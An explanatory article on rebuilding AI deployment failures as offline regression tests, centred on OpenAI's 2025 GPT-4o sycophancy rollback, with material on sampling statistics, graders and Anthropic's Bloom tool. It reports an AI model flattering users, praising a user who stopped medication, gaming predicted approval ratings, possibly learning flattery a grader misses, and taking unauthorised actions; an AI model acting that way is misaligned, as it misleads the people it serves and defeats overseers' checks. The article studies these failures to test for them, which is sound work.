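# Turning AI Failures Found in Deployment into Offline Regression Tests

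## What is an offline test of a deployment failure?

An offline test of a deployment failure recreates, without live users, a situation in which a released AI model misbehaved. A deployment failure is unwanted behaviour that people notice once a model is used by real people or for real tasks. The developer keeps the inputs that led to the behaviour, gives them to a newer model and checks whether it recurs. The method comes from software engineering, where programmers routinely turn bug reports into tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. In May 2025, after the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add such tests for flattery.

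Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she plans to put all her savings into a candle shop and asks for its honest opinion. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and she reports the reply. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. The developer has a new model almost ready and wants to know whether it will do the same. The developer could release the model and wait for complaints, or could give it the conversation up to and including her question and let it write its own answer. The part of the conversation given to the new model is called a conversation prefix.

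A grader, which is a model or rule that labels a reply as showing the failure or not, then decides whether the new answer flatters her. A simple rule, such as a search for certain words, is fast and cheap but will miss most flattery. Human experts judge flattery best, but they are slow and expensive. For a case like this, a developer would normally give a second language model written instructions for judging the reply and compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts, as advised in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

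### How a chat model reaches its users

A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the process OpenAI describes, the model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

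An AI product can change after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each of which involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments. A developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, without any training. Any of these changes can bring back an old fault or cause a new one.

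Before releasing an update, the developer checks the candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations run it on stored or generated inputs. Experts talk to it at length to judge its manner. Safety testers try to provoke harmful output. Then, in a live A/B test, a small share of users gets the new model while the others keep the old one, and the developer compares ratings and patterns of use between the groups. After release, the developer monitors production traffic, which is the conversations and tasks that users bring.

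OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, compares offline and live measurements of sycophancy. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could draw out a bad reply. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI made both measurements itself, called the live one preliminary, and reported only one comparison.

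### From a bug to a rate

In software, a regression is a fault in something that used to work. Programmers guard against regressions with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to the code. If a calendar program once left out 29 February, a programmer adds a test that checks that date. The program returns the same output for the same input, so one failed run is normally enough to show that the bug is back. However, some tests are "flaky", meaning that they pass or fail at random. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. Programmers regard flakiness as a defect in the test and try to remove it.

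A regression evaluation applies the same idea to models: it is an offline evaluation that the developer reruns on each new model to see whether a known failure has returned or worsened. Here the randomness comes from the model being tested, which draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prefix can yield a frank answer one time and a flattering one the next. Even when the developer sets the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, small differences in hardware arithmetic and in how the server groups requests can change the text (Commey, 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*). The developer also cannot compare the new reply with a stored one word for word, because two replies can be equally flattering in entirely different words.

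The user's complaint about the candle shop therefore records only one of the many replies the model could have given. Suppose the old model flattered her in 3 of every 100 replies to that exact prefix. If the developer reran it once, the reply would be clean 97 times out of 100, and the fault would seem to be fixed. Even if the developer reran it 100 times, all the replies would be clean by chance about one time in twenty. The developer can instead estimate the rate of flattery and decide how large a change in it matters.

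Bhardwaj defines a regression in ordinary software as f′(x) ≠ f(x), meaning that the new version's output for input x differs from the old one's. For a system that behaves at random, he defines it as p_new < p_base − δ, where p is the share of acceptable runs and δ is the smallest drop that counts. Besides pass and fail, he allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell. By his calculation, catching a 10-point drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing it takes about 100 runs per scenario. Fifty scenarios then need 5,000 runs, which he prices at $25,000–75,000 for complex agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools. Bhardwaj is arguing for his own cheaper framework, but the statistics do not depend on it. Single chat replies cost much less than agent runs, but detecting rare failures takes far more than 100 runs.

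One prefix is also a narrow test. A model could answer the candle-shop question frankly and still gush over a bad novel. But averaging over every test a developer owns can hide the problem. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, reports a small pilot in which a digital receptionist averaged 23.15 out of 24, but its scores differed by at least 3 points between languages in 5 of 27 groups of equivalent questions. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing, takes up a proposal by Ma and colleagues to work at a level in between, using "slices", which are sets of related cases on which the model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. For example, "users who ask for an honest verdict on a risky plan" would be a slice.

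The rate also depends on context. A model may answer the same question differently after twenty friendly exchanges, under another system prompt, or when the product has stored facts about the user. The probability that a model flatters therefore has a separate value, p(h), for each prefix h. The prevalence of the failure, meaning how often it occurs in real use, is the average of p(h) over all the prefixes that occur in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports prevalence per 100,000 assistant replies because most of the failures it tracks are rare.

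A rebuilt test may not copy the original situation exactly. Its fidelity is how closely behaviour in the test matches behaviour in that situation. When OpenAI replayed incidents in which an internal model had taken unauthorised actions, the model did not always repeat them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes this to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. More runs average out the randomness, but they don't correct for a missing file or a search tool that returns different pages. Even ten thousand runs of a poor copy only give a precise estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in the copy, not in the original situation.

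### Three uses of a rebuilt test

A developer can use a rebuilt test to block a release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of important cases, including failures already seen, that runs automatically whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change. Harmful changes are often meant as improvements. When Commey appended general-purpose rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, its passes fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from supplied documents with citations. A blocking test needs cases that are likely to expose the fault and a threshold that people will respect. Whether they respect it depends partly on company policy. Until the spring of 2025, the tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while the company used tests of hallucination and deception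 more to track progress. It then committed to treating hallucination and deception as grounds for holding a model back.

To forecast how often users will meet the failure after release, a developer needs test cases that match the mix of ordinary traffic, so a collection of past failures is unsuitable. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are test sets of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 system card that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic".

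The third use is to give researchers a score to improve. They change the training data, the reward or the prompt, run the test again and keep whatever raised the score, which is called hill-climbing. Sometimes researchers use the score directly in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal. A test for this purpose has to leave room for improvement and penalise errors in both directions. Anthropic learned this with web search, where a test containing only questions that call for a search would favour a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a flattery test needs good business plans as well as bad ones, because a test with only bad plans would reward a model that calls every plan bad.

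These requirements conflict, so a test that serves one use well can fail at another. Anthropic recommends catching regressions with a suite that the current model passes almost perfectly, but such a suite leaves a researcher little room to measure improvement. A representative sample suits a forecast but makes developing a fix slow: at 30 failures per 100,000 replies, the researcher must generate and grade 100,000 replies to see about 30 failures. Once a team has tuned a model against a set of prompts, a good score on those prompts is weaker evidence for a release decision, because the model may have learned the prompts and not the general lesson. For that decision, developers can keep a held-out test that whoever develops the fix never sees.

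A test built from hard cases can show a failure becoming less common when it is becoming more common overall. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is difficult, and the old model flatters in 20% of the difficult ones and 0.01% of the rest, or about 30 of every 100,000 replies. A new model flatters in only 10% of difficult conversations but in 0.03% of ordinary ones. A test built from the difficult conversations would show the rate falling by half, although the overall rate has risen to about 40 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts for its system cards and launch decisions, but its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they predict live rates less well than replies to a representative sample of recent conversations. OpenAI does not expect representative sampling to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so deliberately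 chosen hard cases are still necessary for rare and severe failures.

### Why speed matters

Evidence from real users arrives slowly. Anthropic says an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach a statistically meaningful result. Complaints can take as long to interpret. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the reports didn't stand out from the normal variation in feedback until late August. Similarly, Anthropic began to investigate complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, in early March 2026 and didn't revert the last of three harmful changes until 20 April.

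An offline test can return a score within an hour if the suite is small and the runs go in parallel. Commey, summarising other studies, gives rough figures of seconds or minutes for automatic checks, hours for a model as judge and days for human graders. Faster results let a team try more fixes. Testing forty candidate fixes one after another would take most of a year in week-long live trials, but only a working week in offline tests of an hour each. Testing offline also means that no user has to receive the bad fixes.

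A fast test helps little, though, if it does not include the failure. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems, and InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that the suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. OpenAI says that progress on tests derived from its own incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it published no figures with that claim.

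How much a developer can rely on offline tests of deployment failures depends on the answers to three questions. Does a model behave in the rebuilt situation as it would in the real one? Can researchers, including automated research agents that propose and try changes themselves, use a quick score to find fixes that also work on held-out tests and with real users? Can tests made from known failures reveal anything about failures nobody has thought of yet?

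## What did the ChatGPT sycophancy failure of 2025 reveal about testing?

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon began posting worrying replies from ChatGPT, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of them. ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. A third reported that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God. These anecdotes show that the behaviour occurred, but not how often.

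OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours, which is probably why Georgetown Law dates it to 29 April. The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the whole episode at about three and a half days. That was long enough to matter, because some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also said the fault went beyond flattery, and that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

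### What the four checks showed

The update had passed through OpenAI's four usual kinds of checks: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test.

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company said the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but later judged that the tests were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy.

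The A/B test also looked good, since users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. All of these depend on what users enjoy, and people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the rewards used in training this update, so it was using the same kind of rating to train the model and to help decide whether it had improved. A model trained to earn approval should earn more of it in a test, whether or not its advice has improved.

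OpenAI does not report how this update scored on the safety evaluations. A pass would probably have meant little, because the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Both kinds of test could miss sycophancy toward a person who wants an honest opinion on a business plan, because that person is not malicious and the plan may not look like a high-stakes subject.

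Only the expert testers noticed anything. In sessions that OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable measurements against a vague unease. It launched the model, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

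Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all of them favourable, and adds that models often feel odd in ways that even specialists struggle to describe. If any tester's discomfort could stop a launch, OpenAI would probably hold back many good models. But instead of ignoring the testers or cancelling the release, it could have collected the conversations that bothered them, run the old and new models on similar ones, and asked other people to compare the replies. OpenAI does not describe any such follow-up.

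### Why the model became more sycophantic

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison called this post "relatively thin". The second, published on 2 May, was much more detailed, though OpenAI still presented its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

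According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the new signal from thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

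An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose training scores two replies to the candle-shop question. On the primary signal, the frank reply gets 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. On predicted user approval, the frank reply gets 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and predicted approval has 20%, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, and training makes frankness more likely. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

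Thumbs ratings may be especially risky as a reward because the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person does both. Someone who has just described a lifelong dream is a poor judge of whether the reply was too kind. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings, and that the chat model could too easily raise the predicted rating without giving better answers. He infers this from OpenAI's description, and the company has not published enough to confirm it.

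Two parts of the product outside the model, the memory feature and the system prompt, may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. If memory matters, a test that starts each conversation with an empty memory will miss part of the problem. Lambert points out that a proper test would need invented users with plausible histories, and that no set of them could cover everyone. On the system prompt, Georgetown Law cites a public post in which Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, said that the update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

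OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes, such as retraining the model with one change left out at a time. So it is unclear whether the changes were harmful only in combination or whether each made the model a little more sycophantic. OpenAI's checks could easily have missed a small increase from a single change, because no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

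### A known problem without a test

The missing test is striking because OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Under the spec, the substance of a factual answer should not depend on the user's phrasing or existing beliefs. When users ask for criticism of their ideas, the model should act as a firm sounding board rather than simply praise them.

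Developers can test the rule for factual questions almost as written, by asking each question once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, then counting how often the answer changes. Researchers had built related tests well before 2025. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 study by Anthropic that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The study found that preference models, which are trained to predict which replies people will favour, often scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above an accurate one that corrected it. OpenAI later identified a similar weakness in its own user feedback. Georgetown Law also lists two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone can download.

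It is less certain that those public tests would have stopped the April release. A model can correct a user's mistake about volcanoes and still applaud a decision to stop taking medication. Detecting this fault requires test conversations about personal decisions and a grader that can tell encouragement from reckless approval. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. So OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy in general but had paid less attention to the setting where it would do the most damage.

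OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as mirroring (imitating the user) and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made any of that research part of its release process. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the failure but not tested for it, which is easier to fix than not foreseeing the problem at all.

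Georgetown Law suggests a broader cause, noting that OpenAI had dissolved a safety team in 2024, that many of its safety researchers had left, and that two weeks before the update the *Financial Times* reported cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. These facts make it plausible that the company was in a hurry, but they don't show that more staff or time would have produced a sycophancy test. OpenAI's account describes a gap in what it chose to measure. Lambert reports that some respected people in AI suspected OpenAI of making the model flattering on purpose and retreating only when users objected. He disagrees, because people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him that keeping users hooked was not a concern in their work. Their statements are indirect evidence, but the rapid rollback is also consistent with a mistake.

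OpenAI's 2 May post conceded most of the criticism of its testing. Besides adding sycophancy tests, the company promised to block launches over behavioural faults even when A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. On 30 July, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check of them. It asked which internal measures OpenAI used, how the April update had scored on them and what score a model needed for release. The only later response Georgetown Law quotes is a spokeswoman's general statement to the *New York Times* that OpenAI was working to understand and reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.

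### The test OpenAI built

The first published results came eight days later, in the GPT-5 system card of 7 August 2025. OpenAI had gone beyond changing the system prompt, which it said has a more limited effect than post-training. It had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, using sycophancy grades as a reward signal.

On the offline evaluation, where lower is better, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.040, compared with 0.052 for the fast version and 0.145 for GPT-4o. (A sentence in the card gives the last two scores in reverse order, but its table is clear.) OpenAI normally compares the reasoning version with o3, an earlier reasoning model, but it gave no sycophancy score for o3, so the public cannot tell how much the reasoning models improved.

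The live measurement corrected the most obvious flaw in the April A/B test. OpenAI again gave the new model to a small share of users, but this time it also graded a random sample of the replies for sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, and these figures did not depend on whether those users liked the replies. OpenAI could in principle have done the same in April, since that trial also produced real replies from the faulty model. Grading a sample of them might have revealed the problem before the full release.

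These results are good evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the GPT-4o then in use, at least by OpenAI's definition, but weaker evidence that the test itself works. Programmers normally run a new regression test on the faulty version first to make sure that it fails. OpenAI did not publish a score for the withdrawn April model. It compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, the version in use since the rollback, so the published figures cannot show whether the new evaluation would have stopped the update that prompted it. The card also does not give a score at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

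OpenAI used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, also produced the offline and live results, the model may partly have learned what that grader misses. The live results help to rule out the possibility that GPT-5 merely learned the test messages, because the users' messages were new, but they don't rule out a shared blind spot in the grading. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used separate graders or how well their verdicts agreed with human judgments. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the obvious kind in the short term, but warns that training against the visible behaviour may eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The published scores can't settle this, because they would fall whether the model flattered users less or flattered them in ways the grader missed.

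### What happened to the test after GPT-5

OpenAI's later system cards emphasized dangers more acute than sycophancy. The GPT-5 card had already listed emotional dependency and mental distress as areas that needed better measurement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced a test for each, built around cases that existing models had handled badly. The share of acceptable replies rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. Some of that gain may come from the choice of cases, because a model will start with a low score on a test made from its own failures. Sycophancy is not among the 13 categories in the table of results.

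That addendum dealt with sensitive conversations, so the omission may mean little. The omission is more notable in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which gave updated baseline safety results for a new pair of models about two weeks later. It discusses mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm at some length but does not mention a sycophancy test. The discussion of results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't mention one either, although OpenAI had by then added simulated conversations for the other three problems. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the models that ordinary ChatGPT users receive by default. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new alignment tests as concerning security boundaries and acting within authorised limits.

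The newer tests overlap with sycophancy but cannot replace a test for it. A chatbot can tell the candle-shop owner that her plan is brilliant without encouraging her to depend on it and without her showing signs of mental illness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a more closely related test, a set of health questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. But OpenAI uses that set to test whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can detect that the patient's opinion influenced the answer, so the score doesn't measure how often the model defers to the patient.

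Perhaps the sycophancy test became too easy. The reasoning version of GPT-5 already scored 0.040, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI has retired other tests for this reason, but in those cases it said so. In the GPT-5 card, it announced that it would soon stop publishing an older test of disallowed content because recent models passed it almost perfectly. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it explained that it had dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. The GPT-5.1 addendum gives no such explanation for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately, or may have absorbed it into another one.

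A test that every current model passes can still catch a relapse, and a sycophancy result would have been valuable for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI described the model as more conversational than its earlier chat model, and a change in conversational style had worried some expert testers in April. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, and early measurements from live use also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. A sycophancy score alongside those results would have shown whether the friendlier model had also become more flattering.

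## How is a reported failure turned into a repeatable test?

A developer usually starts with one conversation. In the candle-shop case, that means the user's messages, the reply that called her plan brilliant and perhaps her complaint. The developer should also save the system prompt, any stored facts about the user and anything a tool returned, because the flattery may have depended on them. For the digital receptionist that Meng studied, a stored failure includes the question and reply, the language, the topic, the rule that the reply broke, the run that produced it, its score, the result of any human review and whether the failure came back after the repair.

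### Cleaning and defining the case

The developer has to remove personal data before using the conversation. For their main forecasting study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats and enterprise customers. Software then removed account identifiers and other identifying details. They also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons, so the study would not have included a conversation in which a user uploaded her business plan.

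Cleaning can also remove the cause of the failure. Suppose the user wrote that the savings came from her late mother. Changing the name of her town probably makes no difference, but deleting the mention of the inheritance may remove the emotional pressure that led the model to flatter her. The developer can check by running the old model many times on the cleaned conversation. If the model rarely flatters her, either the cleaning removed something important or the original reply was rare to begin with.

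Next, the developer has to define exactly what counts as a failure, because "the reply is sycophantic" is too open to interpretation. Commey recommends breaking a vague requirement into checkable properties. For a chatbot that answers from a company's documents, "accurate" might mean that the documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. For the candle shop, the developer could write that a reply fails if the user asks for an honest opinion of a plan with a serious and visible risk, and the reply endorses the plan without clearly stating that risk. The definition also has to cover borderline cases. Praising the shop's name is harmless if a warning follows, but the developer must decide whether a reply passes when the warning appears only in the ninth item of a cheerful list.

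Two people can then label the same 50 or so replies separately. Their raw agreement can mislead when failures are uncommon. If each of them marked 10% of the replies as flattering at random, they would still agree on 82%, mostly because both had marked a reply as fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each person marks 10% of the replies as flattering and they agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The replies they disagree on are more useful than the statistic, because they show where the definition is unclear.

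### Three sources of inputs

The simplest input is the original conversation up to the failed response. It keeps the user's wording and the earlier turns, and the developer knows that a model has failed there at least once, but it covers only one situation.

The developer can also collect similar production prompts on which models failed, as OpenAI does for its Challenging Prompts. This keeps the variety in how real users write, including their typos and half-explained plans. But only a company with access to the logs can do this, and the collection will include only failures that a person or a grader noticed.

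Choosing prompts because a model failed on them can also make the model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 10,000 users ask a model to judge a risky plan, and it has a 5% chance of flattering each of them. About 500 users get a flattering reply, and the developer collects their prompts. If the developer reruns the same model on those 500 prompts, only about 25 of the new replies will be flattering. That is a 95% drop, although the model hasn't changed. The developer should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one. Even then, the comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the prompts were chosen for the old model's weaknesses. Collecting prompts that several models failed on reduces this bias.

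Finally, a language model can write new variants from a description of the failure. These can cover situations that no user has reported, and outside researchers can make and share them without private logs. Anthropic adds that evaluations take a long time to build by hand, and that they become obsolete when they leak into the training data of later models or when models outgrow them. A developer can replace a generated set with little work. But invented users may not write or behave like real ones, and the set doesn't show how often real users get into such situations.

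These sources work well together. The original prefix is a quick first check, the collected prompts show whether a fix works for real users, and generated variants cover cases the other two miss. Commey suggests 50–200 cases for a set that a team reruns after every change.

### How Bloom generates variants

Anthropic's Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully documented tool for generating variants. A researcher first writes a "seed", a configuration file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as conversation length. Bloom then works in four stages.

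In the first stage, called understanding, a model reads the description and the examples and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. For the candle shop, it might note that the user had already made up her mind and wanted support. In the ideation stage, a model writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and an example of what the failure might look like. One might involve a nurse who wants to leave her job to write novels.

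In the third stage, the rollout, a model simulates the nurse and any tools the scenario needs. It talks to the model under test until that model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length. In the judgment stage, another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and rates other qualities, such as realism. A separate model then summarises all the transcripts. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

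Gupta and colleagues built a benchmark for "delusional sycophancy", in which a model supports and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Some of the ChatGPT failures of April 2025 were similar. They gave Bloom two real transcripts of health-related sycophancy, and it generated five-turn conversations, such as one with a user who believes in telepathic contact with a pet. They ran three sets of 100 conversations on each of 16 models. Designing and generating this benchmark and three others took only a few days.

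The example transcripts tie the generated test to the reported failure. In a benchmark on whether models favour their own work when judging, adding one example raised the elicitation rate, while further examples of the same kind added little. Without an example, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to write scenarios in a different format, which was valid but drew out less of the bias. The generated tests can also pick up quirks from the examples. In an experiment with political questions, emotionally or ideologically charged examples made the generated questions more charged, so a strange complaint could produce a set of strange tests. Bloom's diversity setting controls repetition. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten distinct scenarios and several variations on each.

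To check whether Bloom's scores were valid, the team tested it on models with known faults. For each of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, they wrote a system prompt that told a Claude model to behave that way. They hid the prompts from the simulated user and the judge, then ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours, with or without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion, where the team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong fault, but an update that raises flattery from 1% to 2% would be far harder to detect in 50 conversations.

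An elicitation rate also depends heavily on the simulated user. One of the altered models became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its average score was about one point above the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, and about six points above when other models did. The simulated user also tries to draw out the failure, which most real users don't do. A rate of 20% therefore means that this particular simulated user succeeded in a fifth of its attempts. Gupta and colleagues advise quoting every Bloom result with its seed.

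Rerunning the same seed in Bloom produces new conversations, which complicates regression testing. Repeated sets generally gave similar rates, but a developer who needs identical inputs can keep the prompts constant in single-turn tests. Bloom is also poorly suited to checking whether code works or a mathematical solution is correct, because the judge may not be able to tell.

### Checking the grader

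A grader can flag a good reply or miss a bad one, sometimes because it lacks the information it needs. Meng's automatic judge scored answers one at a time, and one of its criteria was whether the receptionist treated the same question consistently in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The judge was not given the other two answers, so its scores on that criterion bunched too closely together to be useful. A sycophancy grader that is given only the last reply could make a similar mistake if the user had mentioned her debts ten messages earlier.

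Meng's judge also gave some answers low scores and then labelled them "excellent" for risk. Meng therefore uses it only to sort answers, and people review those that look risky, score badly or get an uncertain judgement. Some graders are also inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores rarely changed, but GPT-5's varied considerably. Repeating the grading reveals this inconsistency, but not errors that a grader makes every time.

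Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its scores with human scores. The Bloom team scored 40 transcripts by hand and measured the Spearman correlation with the judge's scores, which shows how similarly the two rank the transcripts. It was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are respectable results, since Commey gives 0.70–0.85 as the usual range for model judges. But a judge that added two points to every score would have the same rank correlation and would push many more transcripts over the threshold of 7. The team therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus agreed with people best at the two extremes. They found no consistent pattern in the few cases of serious disagreement.

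The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or little more than three each, which is too few to show that Bloom's judge is reliable on flattery in particular. The team had also improved the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made, which probably helped those two models rank highest. A developer would do better to label a separate set of transcripts for each failure, include plenty of near misses, and set some of the labels aside while adjusting the grader's instructions.

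False alarms matter most when the failure is rare. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the grader flags ps + (1 − p)f of all replies. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If the true rate on hard prompts falls from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, so the improvement is still visible. If the true rate in ordinary traffic falls from 40 to 20 per 100,000, the flagged rate falls from about 1,036 to 1,018 per 100,000, and nearly all of the flagged replies are false alarms.

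A small set of human labels will not reveal this problem. To be 95% confident that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 good replies, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 good replies with no false alarms. It is more practical for people to reread everything the grader flags, plus a sample of what it passes. In this example, they would reread about 1,000 flagged replies for every 100,000 graded. Commey puts human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand cases, compared with $10–50 for a model judge, so the rereading is affordable for an important test. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they warn that their published rates come from those graders and may be imperfect.

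### Adding cases the model should get right

The developer adds benign counterparts so that the test doesn't reward a model for discouraging everyone. These conversations resemble the failure but call for a different reply. For example, the user might be risking a small sum she can afford to lose, or might have already signed the lease and want help with opening day. A reply fails here if it invents objections or lectures her. The most informative counterpart changes a single fact in the original conversation. Bloom can't guarantee that only one fact will change, so a person should write these pairs or at least check them.

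A repair can also damage behaviour unrelated to the complaint. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from Fastino Labs that repairs small models already in use. It starts with logged cases that a person or a grader has marked as passes or failures. It groups the failures by pattern and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as hopelessly ambiguous requests. It then writes new inputs for each remaining pattern to check whether the weakness is systematic.

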